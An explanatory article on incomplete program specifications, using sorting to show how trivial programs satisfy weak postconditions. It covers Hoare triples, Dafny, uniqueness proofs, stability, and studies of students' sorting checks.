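# Incomplete specifications and the trivial programs that satisfy them: the case of sorting

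## What it means for a program to satisfy a specification

A specification states precisely which outputs a program may return for each input. For example, a specification of sorting might require only that the output be in order, meaning that no element is smaller than the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, because an empty list has no elements to be out of order.

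Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input, whereas testing checks only some of them. *DafnyCert* (2026), a paper on certifying the strength of specifications, notes that engineers have verified an operating system kernel, a C compiler and a cryptographic library. But if a specification is weak, meaning that it allows outputs its author would call wrong, a trivial program may provably satisfy it without doing the intended task.

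*Interfaces and Specifications* (Pucella, 2009), a lecture for students, uses the example of Alice, who needs a sorting function, and Bob, who writes it. The specification is what Alice may assume about the function and what Bob must guarantee. If Alice requires only ordered output, a function that returns a list holding only the first element of the input satisfies the specification. Bob can deliver this function because Alice forgot to require that the output be a rearrangement of the input.

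### Specifications as sets of pairs

A program satisfies a specification when every input-output pair the program can produce is one the specification allows. If the specification is treated as the set S of pairs it allows, and the program as the set P of pairs it can produce, this condition is P ⊆ S.

For the input [3, 1, 2], the ordered-only specification contains the pair ([3, 1, 2], [1, 2, 3]), which is what Alice wants. It also contains ([3, 1, 2], [7]) and ([3, 1, 2], []). The program that always returns an empty list consists of the pairs (x, []) for every list x, and the specification contains all of them.

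Meyer and Weber (2025), in *Programming Really Is Simple Mathematics*, build a theory of programming on this idea. They define programs and specifications the same way, as a relation between starting and final states plus a set of acceptable starting states. They can then define correctness with the ordinary subset operator. They use a relation rather than a function because one input may have several acceptable results. Their square-root example relates each number to any number whose square is approximately equal to it, so it relates 4 to both 2 and −2. A specification can also be too strict for any program to satisfy. If the square-root specification accepts −4 as an input, no real number is an acceptable output, and Meyer and Weber call such a specification infeasible.

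MIT's course text *Designing Specifications* (2026) illustrates this idea with a space of all possible programs, in which each program is a point. A specification defines a region of that space, and a stronger specification defines a smaller region. If a specification requires only that the output be ordered, its region contains every correct sorting program, but also Bob's function and the program that returns an empty list. The specification doesn't distinguish the programs Alice had in mind from the others in the region.

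### Preconditions, postconditions and the Hoare triple

Nobody can list an infinite set of pairs, so people describe it with two conditions. The precondition states what the program may assume about its input, and the postcondition states what it must guarantee about its output. C. A. R. Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) introduced a notation that joins both conditions to a program. Its modern form, the Hoare triple {P} C {Q}, means that if P holds before the program C runs, then Q holds when C finishes. (P here is a condition, no longer a set of pairs.) Gordon's *Background reading on Hoare Logic* (2016) gives {X = 1} X := X + 1 {X = 2} as a true triple, which would be false if the 2 were a 3.

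The two conditions, read as an implication, determine which pairs the specification admits. It admits a pair (x, y) when Pre(x) ⇒ Post(x, y) is true. An implication with a false left side counts as true, so the specification admits any output for inputs that violate the precondition.

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, a tool that checks by proof, for all inputs, that a program meets its specification. In Dafny the word `requires` introduces a precondition and `ensures` a postcondition. The official guide to Dafny uses a method that should return the absolute value of a whole number, and at one point gives it this body:

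```
method Abs(x: int) returns (y: int)
  ensures 0 <= y
{
  y := 0;
}
```

The Dafny guide first specifies an absolute value method, which takes x and returns y, with no precondition and a postcondition that y is at least 0. Dafny therefore accepts a method that returns 0 for every input. The guide then adds a clause requiring y to equal x whenever x is at least 0. This rules out returning 0 for the input 3, but any non-negative answer still passes for −5. A third clause requires y to equal −x when x is negative, so only the absolute value satisfies the full specification.

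A weak postcondition causes problems even when the method body is correct. Dafny verifies each method separately and, at each call, uses only the specification of the called method. Suppose `Abs` has a correct body but its only postcondition is `0 <= y`. Dafny cannot prove in a calling method that `Abs(3)` returns 3, because a method that always returns 0 would also satisfy the specification.

A postcondition that is always true is one extreme. It admits every pair, and Gordon lists {P} C {T}, where T is the condition that always holds, as true for every precondition P and every program C. The other extreme is a precondition that is never true. In an exercise in the Dafny guide, the reader keeps all three postconditions of `Abs`, changes the body to `y := x + 1`, and looks for a precondition under which the method verifies. If x is at least 0, x + 1 would have to equal x, which is impossible.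 If x is negative, x + 1 would have to equal −x, so x would be −1/2, which is not a whole number. The method therefore verifies only under a precondition that no input meets, such as `requires false`. With the body `y := x + 2`, the same arithmetic leaves exactly one usable input, −1.

The impossible precondition is probably the less dangerous of the two extremes inside fully verified code. Dafny makes every caller prove the precondition, which is possible only in code that never runs. Unverified callers don't have to prove it, so they can still make the call.

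### Programs that never stop

A triple in Hoare's notation describes a program's results only "provided that the program successfully terminates". Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge's *Hoare Logic* course give the example {X = 1} WHILE T DO X := X {Y = 2}. The program loops forever and never changes Y, but the triple is true because a program that never finishes produces no pairs, and the empty set is a subset of every set.

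A program is partially correct if, whenever it stops on an input that meets the precondition, its answer is right. It is totally correct if it also stops on every such input. Manna and Pnueli (1974), in *Axiomatic Approach to Total Correctness of Programs*, extended Hoare's method so that one proof could establish both that a program stops and that its answer is right. Dafny also proves termination, except for loops that the programmer has marked as exempt.

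Requiring termination rules out a program that loops forever, but not one that returns an empty list, since that program stops immediately.

Hoare's worked example has both problems. His program divides x by y through repeated subtraction, leaving a quotient q and a remainder r, and he proves that at the end r is less than y and x = r + y × q. He calls this a necessary but not sufficient condition for correctness. If y is 0, the loop subtracts 0 forever and the theorem remains true. A trivial program can also meet the postcondition, without doing any division, by setting x, q and r to 0 and y to 1, since 0 is less than 1 and 0 = 0 + 1 × 0. This trick works because the postcondition concerns only the final values of x and y, which the program is free to overwrite. Gordon, specifying a program that swaps two values, uses extra variables to record the initial values, which would also fix the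 division example. Dafny blocks this particular trick by making input parameters read-only.

### What a verifier checks

In the simple verifier described in the University of Cambridge slides, someone first annotates the program with conditions that should hold at intermediate points, especially loop invariants, which stay true each time round a loop. The tool then turns the annotated program into purely logical statements called verification conditions. If a theorem prover can prove them all, the triple holds.

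Under the weak specification, the verification condition for the version of `Abs` that always returns 0 reduces to 0 ≤ 0. Under the full specification, the condition would be that 0 equals the absolute value of x for every whole number x. This is false when x is 3, so Dafny would reject the method. A rejection is harder to interpret than an acceptance, because either the code violates the specification or the prover failed to find a proof that exists. According to the Dafny guide, it can be difficult to tell which.

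So a successful run of the verifier shows that the specification allows every input-output pair the program produces, but not how many other pairs the specification allows.

### Soundness and completeness

The inclusion can run in two directions, and each has a name. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, a paper on training language models to write Dafny specifications, call a specification sound when P ⊆ S: it accepts everything the program can do. They call it complete when S ⊆ P: it accepts nothing that the program cannot do. When both hold, the specification and the program are the same set of pairs. Dafny checks soundness only. (Logicians also use "sound" and "complete" of systems of proof rules, which is a separate matter.)

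Their example is a method that returns the largest element of an array, or −1 if the array is empty. The specification requires a non-empty array and guarantees that the result is no smaller than any element. It is sound, and Dafny verifies it, but it is incomplete in two ways. The postcondition is too weak, since it allows the method to return 100 for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5]. The precondition is too strong, since it excludes the empty array and so allows any result for it, although the method always returns −1 in that case. Huang and colleagues repair the specification by dropping the precondition and adding two clauses: the result is −1 for an empty array, and otherwise it is one of the elements.

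These definitions compare a specification with a program, so a specification can meet them and still be wrong if the program is wrong. Suppose the program always returns an empty list. The specification "the output is the empty list" is then both sound and complete, but neither the specification nor the program is useful to Alice.

Alice cares about her own intent. A specification is sound relative to that intent if it accepts every behaviour she would call correct, and complete if it rejects every behaviour she would call incorrect. The ordered-only specification is sound, because every properly sorted list is in order, but it is very far from complete. *Intent Formalization* (2026), a paper on turning what users want into specifications, likewise defines completeness as the rejection of incorrect implementations, and argues that only the user can settle whether a specification is right.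 In *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, Lahiri (2024) explains that the check between code and specification can be defined mechanically because both are formal objects, but intent comes in ordinary language, and no algorithm can guarantee that a formula matches it. Researchers therefore often use a finite set of tests instead, sometimes with deliberately altered outputs, known as mutants, that a good specification should reject.

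In 1969, Hoare wrote that the most important property of a program is whether it does what its user wants. He offered his proof methods for cases where someone can state those wishes rigorously.

### Deliberate freedom and accidental weakness

A good specification may allow several outputs for one input. The MIT text specifies a function that searches an array for a value and may return any position where the value occurs. For the value 5 in the array [5, 7, 5], counting from 0, both 0 and 2 are acceptable. A program that searches from the front and one that searches from the back therefore both satisfy the specification. The text calls such specifications underdetermined and treats the freedom as useful because the implementor can later switch to a faster method without breaking anyone's code. It also warns against specifications that are too strong, such as one that guarantees to open a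 named file even though the file system may not permit it.

Hoare counted this kind of freedom among the advantages of his approach. When a sum grew too large to store, some computers of his day gave no result, some gave the largest number they could hold, and others wrapped around to zero. He thought a language standard should leave the choice open, since otherwise nobody could implement the language efficiently on different hardware.

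A reader cannot tell from the formula alone whether a specification allows several outputs deliberately or by accident. The search function allows two answers for [5, 7, 5], and whoever specified it would accept either. The weak `Abs` allows infinitely many answers for 3, but its writer wanted only 3 and failed to write that down. The freedom in the square-root relation could be deliberate or accidental. An output of −2 for the input 4 is fine for someone who wants any solution of an equation but wrong for someone computing the length of a side.

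This is a problem for automatic measures of strength. *DafnyCert* counts a specification as strong when it allows at most one output for each input. By that standard, "the output is the empty list" is strong, while the search specification is weak even though its author intended it as written. Measuring completeness against a program has a similar problem. The search specification is incomplete compared with the program that searches from the front, because it allows the answer 2 for [5, 7, 5], which that program never returns. A tool can find the extra outputs, but someone who knows what the program is for has to decide whether they should be allowed.

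## Specifying a sorting function clause by clause

For the input [3, 1, 2, 1], Alice wants only [1, 1, 2, 3]. Sorting is a good test case because what the user wants is unusually easy to state, and anyone can work out which outputs a clause allows and compare them with the one she wants.

### Why the empty list counts as ordered

A list a is ordered if a[i] ≤ a[j] for all positions i and j with i < j. A counterexample is a pair of positions where the earlier element is larger. An empty list has no pairs of positions, so it has no counterexample and is ordered. Logicians call a "for all" statement with nothing to apply to vacuously true. *Week 9*, a chapter of course notes for the proof language Lean, includes a machine-checked proof that the empty list is sorted, with the comment "vacuously". A one-element list has no pairs of positions either, so Bob's function, which returns only the first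 element, also met Alice's specification vacuously.

A program that always returns an empty list satisfies the order clause, because the clause constrains only the output. An automatic repair tool once produced such a program. To rule it out, a clause has to refer to the input too. Declaring the empty list unordered would not help, because the empty list is the right output for an empty input, and a specification that excluded it would exclude every correct sort.

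Many programmers also call an ordered list monotonic, which can lead to a different mistake because the word means something else for functions. A function f is monotonic if x ≤ y implies f(x) ≤ f(y). Every constant function is monotonic, because f(x) and f(y) are always equal, but a correct sort may not be. For example, dictionary order, which compares two lists at the first place where they differ, puts [1, 9] before [2, 0]. Sorting turns these lists into [1, 9] and [0, 2], which reverses their order. A specification that required sorting to be monotonic in this sense would therefore reject a correct sort but accept the trivial program that returns the same list for every input.

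An array that a program sorts in place keeps its n cells, so returning an empty one is not an option. A different trivial program takes its place. University of Washington's *Another classic mis-specification*, a lecture slide, pairs the ordered-only postcondition with this loop:

```
for i := 1 to n do a[i] := i
```

The loop turns [3, 1, 2, 1] into [1, 2, 3, 4]. The result has six pairs of positions, and all six are in order, so it does not satisfy the ordering clause vacuously. The slide fixes the specification by adding a second clause, which requires the new array to be a permutation of the old one, meaning a rearrangement in which every element appears the same number of times as before.

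### How many outputs each clause allows

Several clauses are weaker than the permutation clause, though they may at first seem to be adequate replacements. The table shows how many lists of whole numbers each combination of clauses allows for the input [3, 1, 2, 1].

| Clauses | Allowed outputs | A wrong output that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | unlimited | [] |
| Ordered, same length as the input | unlimited | [0, 0, 0, 0] |
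| Ordered, same length, every output element occurs in the input | 15 | [1, 1, 1, 1] |
| Ordered, same set of elements | unlimited | [1, 2, 3] |
| Ordered, same set of elements, same length | 3 | [1, 2, 2, 3] |
| Permutation, not necessarily ordered | 12 | [3, 1, 2, 1] |
| Ordered, permutation | 1 | none |

*Choosing properties in practice, part 1*, on the programming site F# for Fun and Profit, arrives at the permutation clause by imagining a malicious programmer who tries to pass every check without sorting. This programmer passes the order check by returning an empty list. The article then adds a length check, and the programmer repeats the first element until the list is long enough, which gives [3, 3, 3, 3] for Alice's input. That output would also pass a check that every element comes from the input.

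There are 15 ordered lists because an ordered list of 1s, 2s and 3s depends only on how many of each it contains, and four places can be divided among three values in 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 ways. If all three values have to occur, they take up three of the places, and the fourth can hold an extra 1, 2 or 3. That leaves three possible lists, of which only the one with the extra 1 is correct.

These last three candidates contain the same set of elements but different multisets. Unlike a set, a multiset, or bag, records how often each element occurs. A program that sorts and drops duplicates preserves the set, which is why [1, 2, 3] passes in the fourth row. The permutation clause requires equal multisets, so every value must occur exactly as often in the output as in the input.

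*FitSpec* (Braquehais and Runciman, 2016) found this gap automatically, using a tool for the programming language Haskell. The tool takes a correct function and a list of properties that should describe it, makes mutants by changing the function's output on a few small inputs, and reports the smallest mutant that still satisfies the properties. Changing a single output is enough to expose a weak sorting specification, because clauses like those in the table apply to each input-output pair separately.

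Braquehais and Runciman gave the tool five properties of sorting: the output is ordered, it has the same length as the input, it contains every value in the input, it contains no other values, and its first element is the minimum. Three of 4,000 mutants survived, the smallest of which returned [0, 1, 1] for [0, 0, 1]. Adding a property that compares the number of occurrences of each value eliminated the survivors and made the length and membership properties redundant. This property and the ordering property were enough by themselves.

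The permutation clause is just as weak on its own. A program that returns its input unchanged satisfies it, and so does one that reverses its input. *Week 9* mistakenly names the empty list and a constant list as outputs that would satisfy this clause alone; the empty list is a permutation only of itself.

Clauses can also compare two runs of the same program. F# for Fun and Profit tries requiring that adding 1 to every element and then sorting give the same result as sorting and then adding 1. A program that returns its input unchanged passes. A later attempt requires that negating every element and then sorting give the same result as sorting, negating and then reversing. Returning the input unchanged now fails, but a program that always returns the empty list still passes, because negating and reversing an empty list leaves it empty.

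### Why only one ordered permutation exists

The last row of the table holds for every input, not just this one, provided the order is total, transitive and antisymmetric. Total means that for any elements x and y, at least one of x ≤ y and y ≤ x holds. Transitive means that x ≤ y and y ≤ z imply x ≤ z. Antisymmetric means that x ≤ y and y ≤ x both hold only when x and y are the same element. The usual order on whole numbers has all three properties.

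If two ordered lists, ys and zs, are both permutations of the same input, they are equal. They contain each element the same number of times, so they have the same length n. The proof is by induction on n.

If n = 0, both lists are empty and therefore equal.

If n > 0, let y be the first element of ys and z the first element of zs. Since zs is ordered and contains y, z ≤ y. Likewise, y ≤ z, so y = z by antisymmetry. Removing this element from the front of both lists leaves two ordered lists of length n − 1 that contain the same elements equally often. By the induction hypothesis these remainders are equal, so ys and zs are equal.

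Totality also guarantees that an ordered permutation exists. If an input contained two elements that were incomparable under the order, no arrangement of it would be ordered. In *Symmetries in Sorting*, Choudhury and Wong (2025) include the uniqueness result in a larger development that they checked by machine in the proof language Agda.

### Uniqueness as a test of completeness

The same question makes sense for any specification: can two different outputs both be allowed for one input? The answer is no when, for all x, o₁ and o₂,

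Pre(x) ∧ Post(x, o₁) ∧ Post(x, o₂) ⇒ o₁ = o₂.

Checking that a specification allows only one output for each valid input is a way to check completeness without a reference program. Suppose Dafny has verified some terminating program against the specification. For every valid input, the program's output is then one that the specification allows. If the specification allows only one, it rejects every output except the program's. The same argument applies to Alice's intent. If the specification is sound, meaning that it allows the output she wants, and it allows only one output, then it rejects all others and is therefore complete.

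A failed test can reveal what the specification is missing. Comparing the outputs [1, 1, 2, 3] and [1, 2, 2, 3], for example, shows that the specification does not constrain how often each element occurs.

Braquehais and Runciman use a version of this test to define completeness. A list of properties is complete if no other function satisfies all of them. Because the definition considers whole functions, it also covers properties that compare several runs. Their example is logical negation, which turns true into false and false into true. The property "negating twice gives back the original value" is incomplete, because a function that returns its input unchanged also has it. Adding "negating true gives false" leaves only one function. However, their tool tries a finite number of mutants, so finding no survivors suggests completeness without proving it.

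A specification can allow exactly one output and still be wrong. If Alice types ≥ where she meant ≤, the permutation clause and the mistaken order clause together allow only [3, 2, 1, 1]. "The output is the empty list" also allows only one output, so it passes a uniqueness check, as it passed under *DafnyCert*'s measure of strength.

A contradictory specification also passes the uniqueness test. Suppose it requires an ordered permutation that is one element longer than the input. No output qualifies, so no two different outputs qualify, and the uniqueness formula is vacuously true. The test must therefore be paired with a proof that every valid input has at least one allowed output.

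The opposite error occurs when a specification deliberately allows several outputs. For example, MIT's search function may return any position where a value occurs, so it fails the test even though nothing is wrong with it.

### A compiler that demands a proof of uniqueness

*Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) builds the uniqueness test and a matching existence test into a programming language. The programmer writes constraints and no executable code. A conventional translator turns the constraints into Dafny statements with gaps, a language model fills the gaps with a program and proofs, and Dafny checks the result. For each function, the model must prove that at least one output satisfies the constraints and that any two such outputs are equal. It must also supply a program that terminates and satisfies the constraints.

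Their introductory example is the maximum of a non-empty list. The output r must occur in the list, and every element of the list must be ≤ r. If two numbers satisfy these constraints, each occurs in the list and so each is ≤ the other, which makes them equal. Without the first constraint, both 4 and 100 would qualify for [3, 1, 4], and the uniqueness proof would be impossible. Huang and colleagues' weak specification of a maximum omits the same constraint. Dafny on its own accepted that specification, but Djinnlang's compiler would reject it.

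Henniger and colleagues first define a permutation as a list of the same length in which every element of the input occurs as often as it does in the input. The length condition is needed because the counts cover only values that occur in the input. Without it, [1, 1, 2, 3, 9] would be a permutation of [3, 1, 2, 1]. They then define the sorted list as a permutation of the input in ascending order. To prove that there is only one such list, the model has to show that ≤ is a total order on whole numbers. If someone reuses the definition for a data type whose ≤ is not a total order, the verification fails.

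The permutation definition allows many outputs for one input, and Djinnlang has a separate kind of declaration, called a relation, for this deliberate freedom. A relation never becomes executable code, and any function that uses one must add constraints until only one output is possible. In Henniger and colleagues' Sudoku solver, for instance, a relation describes all the valid ways to complete a grid, and the solver must return the one that comes first in dictionary order. Requiring a single output is stricter than many programmers would like, since the exact wording of an error message, for example, usually doesn't matter. Henniger and colleagues list some relaxation of the rule as future work.

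Their specification for writing a number as text shows which mistakes the uniqueness proof can catch. If the programmer gets an index wrong by one, the first character is unconstrained, so several texts qualify and the proof fails. If the programmer computes each digit as the remainder after division by 100 instead of 10, the constraints still determine one output, so the uniqueness proof misses the mistake. Catching it requires a redundant line that limits every character to at most "9". The wrong formula contradicts that line for some numbers, so no output exists for them and the existence proof fails. Henniger and colleagues therefore advise programmers to state the same requirement in several ways.

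Djinnlang's own translator is also written in Djinnlang, in 4,088 lines of constraints. During drafting, four proof obligations turned out to be impossible to satisfy, each because the draft contained a real error. Other failed proofs could be much less informative, because an unsatisfiable specification, a hard proof and a weak model may all end in a timeout.

### Records with equal keys

People often sort records by one of their fields, called the key. Give the numbers in Alice's input labels, so that it becomes (3, a), (1, b), (2, c), (1, d), and sort by number. The two records with key 1 must come first, but either may precede the other:

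- (1, b), (1, d), (2, c), (3, a)
- (1, d), (1, b), (2, c), (3, a)

Both lists are ordered permutations of the input, so the uniqueness theorem no longer applies. Its proof fails at the step from y ≤ z and z ≤ y to y = z, because records b and d each count as ≤ the other but are different records. A relation that is total and transitive but may lack antisymmetry is called a total preorder. Ten distinct records that share one key have 3,628,800 ordered arrangements, and the specification allows all of them.

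Authors often leave the order of elements with equal keys open on purpose. UT Austin's *Specifications for a Sorting Program* requires that whenever x comes before y in the output, either their keys are equal or x's key comes first in the chosen order. A Brown University assignment on sorting people by age explicitly allows people of the same age to appear in any order. Djinnlang's compiler would reject both specifications as definitions of a function.

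A sort is stable if records with equal keys keep the relative order they had in the input. Henglein (2008), in *What is a Sorting Function?*, states this as the requirement that, for every key, the records with that key form the same subsequence in the output as in the input. For the labelled input, this leaves only the list with b before d. For any input, the order clause fixes where each group of equal keys goes and the stability clause fixes the arrangement inside each group, so exactly one output satisfies both. The stability clause also implies the permutation clause, since two lists whose groups match contain the same records.

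Henglein illustrates why this matters with a mailbox. Sorting messages by date and then by sender groups them by sender and keeps each sender's messages in date order, but only if the second sort is stable. With plain numbers or words, stability makes no visible difference. If the input is "foo", "bar", "foo", the output doesn't show which "foo" came first in the input.

Adding the stability clause just to pass the uniqueness test would needlessly rule out unstable methods, such as the widely used Quicksort, in applications where the order of equal records doesn't matter.

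### What the full formula leaves open

Even for plain numbers, the specification "the output is an ordered permutation of the input" constrains only what a program returns. Under partial correctness, a program that loops forever satisfies it because it never returns anything.

The formula does not limit running time either. The language Curry, whose functions may return several alternative values, can execute the specification almost as it stands. In *Equivalence Checking of Non-deterministic Operations*, Antoy and Hanus (2019) define one operation that produces the permutations of a list and another that selects an ordered one. The result sorts correctly, but 20 distinct elements have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ permutations, and a computer trying a billion per second would need up to 77 years to find the ordered one.

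Checking the permutation clause can be as slow as satisfying it this way. F# for Fun and Profit at first tested whether one list was a permutation of another by generating every permutation, and the test hung. The replacement test goes through one list and, for each element, deletes one match from the other. It then checks that nothing is left over.

Antoy and Hanus also show that two sorts that produce the same complete lists can behave differently inside a larger program. Curry computes only as much of a value as the rest of the program uses. In one version of their sort, the order check passes each element on as soon as it has established that the element is no larger than the next. If the program uses only the first element of the sorted version of [3, 2, 1], this version can return 2 as well as 1, because in the arrangement [2, 3, 1] the check passes on the 2 after establishing that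 2 ≤ 3, without ever comparing 3 with 1. If the program uses the whole list, the result is always [1, 2, 3].

The Djinnlang experiments measured how far verified programs can differ in speed. Henniger and colleagues had two language models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT 6 Astra, implement the same three specifications. Both completed all 256 proof obligations. On a set of hard Sudoku puzzles, Claude Fable 5.1's solver took 0.13 seconds after a round of optimisation, and GPT 6 Astra's took 47.8 seconds. GPT 6 Astra's first solver had not finished after 900 seconds. Dafny had also verified GPT 6 Astra's first data-compression program, but it ran out of stack memory and crashed within about a tenth of a second. Henniger and colleagues say their constraints leave speed, among other things, to the model, and they plan a way to specify it.

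The specification also assumes that the comparison is a proper order. Sorting routines often let the programmer supply the comparison, and usually nothing checks that it meets this requirement. Henglein notes that Haskell's library function `sortBy` accepts any comparison of the right type, but if the comparison is not an order, the resulting function does not sort.

Some specifications define "ordered" by comparing all pairs of positions, and others compare only neighbours. The two definitions are equivalent if ≤ is transitive, but can differ if it isn't. For example, if ≤ means "loses to or equals" in the game rock, paper, scissors, the only arrangements of the three moves that pass the neighbour test are [rock, paper, scissors], [paper, scissors, rock] and [scissors, rock, paper]. No arrangement passes the all-pairs test, because in each of these three the last element loses to the first.

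Floating-point numbers can cause similar trouble. They include a special value, NaN ("not a number"), for results such as 0/0, and every "less than" comparison with NaN is false. In the list [2, NaN, 1], no element is less than the one before it, so a check that looks only for such an element accepts the list as ordered.

### Defining sorting without a given order

All the specifications above take the order as given. Henglein asks what makes a function a sorting function when nobody supplies an order and only its inputs and outputs are available.

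The function must return a permutation of every input, which excludes the program that always returns an empty list. Its outputs should also respect some order, but this requirement alone excludes no function, because every list is in order when all elements rank equal. Henglein therefore takes the most discriminating order that all the function's outputs respect, and requires that the function use nothing about an element except its rank in that order. If elements of the input are replaced with others of equal rank, the output must change only by the same replacements. Henglein calls such a function parametric, and defines a sorting function as a parametric function that permutes its input.

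A function that lists the even numbers of its input first and then the odd ones, keeping each group in its original sequence, is a sorting function by this definition. Its order ranks all even numbers equal and puts them before all odd ones. If we change one case so that the function returns [8, 6, 15] for [6, 8, 15], it is no longer a sorting function, even though every output still has the even numbers first. Since 6 and 8 have equal rank, exchanging them in the input should exchange them in the output, but the function already returned [8, 6, 15] for [8, 6, 15]. The altered function must therefore depend on something other than rank.

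One can recover a sorting function's order by running it on [x, y] and on [y, x]. If both runs put x first, x ranks before y. If the two runs give different results, x and y have equal rank.

By this definition, a function that returns its input unchanged is also a sorting function, for the order that ranks all elements equal, and so is a function that sorts in descending order. Henglein proves that stable sorting functions and total preorders correspond one to one, so choosing a stable sorting function amounts to choosing an order. The definition is enough to establish that a program sorts by some order, but Alice still has to say which order she had in mind.

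Choudhury and Wong give a later account of the same kind, in which the function's input is a bag. This rules out the function that returns its input unchanged, because a bag has no sequence to keep. Their sorting function turns each bag into a list of the same elements and obeys two axioms. First, if an output list starts with x, then for any other element y of that list, the function must return [x, y] for the bag containing just x and y. Second, if a list is an output, the list without its first element must also be an output.

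They show with counterexamples that both axioms are needed. One function sorts whole numbers correctly except that it returns [3, 1] for the bag of 1 and 3. It violates the axiom about first elements, since it returns [1, 2, 3] for the bag of 1, 2 and 3. Another function sorts its input and then reverses everything after the first element, giving [1, 4, 3, 2] for the numbers from 1 to 4. It sorts every two-element bag correctly and obeys the axiom about first elements, but it violates the axiom about the rest of the list because [4, 3, 2] is not one of its outputs.

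Choudhury and Wong prove that functions satisfying both axioms correspond one to one to total orders, provided that an algorithm can decide the order and whether two elements are equal. For example, balls in the three colours of the Dutch flag can be sorted in six ways, because three colours have six total orders. Henglein's preorders, which permit ties, give 13 stable sorting functions on the same colours. Neither account determines which function produces the Dutch flag, since that depends on the flag's order of red, white, then blue.

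## Which clauses students leave out of a check for sorting

Leaving out the permutation clause is a well-known mistake, but examples alone don't show how common it is. Wrenn, Nelson and Krishnamurthi (2020) counted such omissions in homework from an introductory computer science course at Brown University. Each student wrote a function that takes two lists of people and decides whether the second is a correctly sorted version of the first. Such a function is an executable specification, because it accepts some input-output pairs and rejects all others.

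The homework was on property-based testing, in which a program generates random inputs, runs the code under test on them and checks that each output relates correctly to its input. Over 90% of the students were in their first semester at university, though they had to complete programming assignments to get into the course. They received the homework a week after the semester began. The task was to sort lists of people, each with a name and an age, by age, with ties in any order.

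### One violated clause at a time

Wrenn and colleagues wanted to know which clause each student had missed, so they split sorting into three: the output has the same size as the input, has the same elements, and is in order. For each clause, they wrote test pairs that violate only that clause. One pair has four copies of a 42-year-old person as the input and seven copies as the output. Both lists are in order and contain only that person, so a check that accepts the pair must be missing the size clause.

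Another group of tests was designed to detect checks that were too strict. The students had a working sorting function, and a tempting shortcut was to compare its result with the proposed output. That check wrongly rejects a valid output that lists two people of the same age in a different order. These tests therefore used an input with several valid orderings and required the check to accept all of them.

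A check that rejects every output would pass all the clause tests, and one that accepts every output would pass the test of alternative orderings. To remove such submissions, Wrenn and colleagues first required each check to accept the valid output in a case that had only one, and to reject an output that violated all three clauses.

Of 205 submissions from 2017 to 2019, 202 passed the screen, and 50 of those failed at least one further test. Checks failed most often on the elements clause (34, or 17% of the 202), followed by size (16) and order (4), and 1 check rejected a valid alternative ordering. A few checks failed in more than one way. So nearly every student remembered the order clause, the only one that Alice wrote down.

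Wrenn and colleagues left empty lists out of the tests because they wanted to learn how students understood sorting, not how they dealt with edge cases. The course's grading did include empty lists, and 16 checks handled them incorrectly, usually by crashing. The study therefore doesn't show how many checks would accept a program that always returns an empty list. That program violates both the size clause and the elements clause, and four checks failed the tests for both.

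Some students had also added preconditions unintentionally. Twenty-seven checks rejected correctly sorted lists that contained negative ages, because the students had used a negative number as the minimum age of an empty list. This was harmless, since the assignment ruled out negative ages. Six other checks rejected lists that contained very old people, although the assignment set no upper limit on age.

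### Why invented elements are easy to miss

An output can violate the elements clause by omitting an element of the input or by adding one. For Alice's input [3, 1, 2, 1], the output [1, 1, 1, 2] omits the 3, while [1, 2, 3, 9] contains every distinct value in the input but adds a 9. Both outputs are in order and have the right length.

Of the 34 checks that failed on elements, 11 failed only because they accepted outputs with new people, and 6 only because they accepted outputs with people missing. Most of the rest failed on pairs of people who differed in a single field, such as the name. For instance, a check that compares only ages accepts an output in which everyone's name has changed.

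Wrenn and colleagues think students overlook invented elements because they imagine how a program might go wrong. A faulty sort could easily repeat an element, but would rarely output a person who was not in the input. A later version of the assignment, Brown University's *Sortacle*, may encourage this way of thinking. In it, the staff suggest altering a correct sorter to produce incorrect ones, and promise not to test with "especially perverse" programs, such as one that fails only on inputs of 19 elements.

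That is a reasonable way to test code written by a person, but not code from a synthesis tool, which searches for a program that satisfies a given specification. Wrenn and colleagues warn that a check without this clause would let such a tool produce a program that its user almost certainly did not want. They note that requiring the output to be a permutation of the input would prevent this, though perhaps with some loss of concreteness.

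The evidence for this explanation is limited. Nobody asked the students what they were thinking, and if the two omissions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 6 would occur by chance about a third of the time. But the same tendency appeared in a second assignment, on topological sorting, where 32 checks accepted outputs with added elements and 22 accepted outputs with missing ones.

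### Topological sorting and stable matching

In topological sorting, the input is a set of pairs that state which item must come before which. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3), the only valid output is [1, 2, 3], but other inputs have many valid outputs. Students in a course on applied logic did much worse when they wrote checks for topological sorting. Of 237 submissions, 40 failed the basic screen, and 106 of the remaining 197 failed a further test. There were 56 failures on elements, 51 on repeated items, 24 on valid alternative orderings and 15 on order.

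Many of these students checked that the output had as many items as the input, but not that the items were the same. Such a check accepts [1, 2, 2] in the example above, since it has three entries.

Wrenn and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from the difference from ordinary sorting. The students were a different group, and they did the assignment in the first week of term, when many were trying out more courses than they would keep. They also had to write a random input generator, which was harder for this problem and seemed to take up most of their time. The programming language may have mattered too. On the researchers' tests, 58 of the 212 Python checks crashed, but none of the 25 Java checks did.

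The introductory students also wrote a check for stable matching, which pairs job candidates with companies according to each side's ranked preferences. A matching is stable if no candidate and company prefer each other to their current partners. The check also had to make sure that nobody was paired twice or left out. Most students could not yet have written a program to solve this problem, although they had the source code of one. Yet only 14 of 200 checks failed, 10 of them on stability.

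This surprised Wrenn and colleagues, who offered two conjectures. Errors may be easier to spot in a more complex problem, or students who can't picture an implementation may be forced to think about what makes an answer valid. The second fits their account of invented elements, but both were meant to explain a low failure rate that turned out to be wrong.

### What the first study missed

Nelson, Rivera and colleagues (2021), a group that included all three researchers from the first study, tested the same submissions again and found many more errors. One reason was that the researchers' own three clauses "do not actually imply correctness", as Nelson and colleagues write. The clauses compared elements as sets, so they allowed [1, 2, 2, 3] as the sorted version of [3, 1, 2, 1]. Braquehais and Runciman's tool had exposed the same gap in 2016.

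Ignoring repetitions in the elements clause helped the method, because a test pair could then violate the size clause alone. If the elements clause counted repetitions, any output of the wrong length would violate it too.

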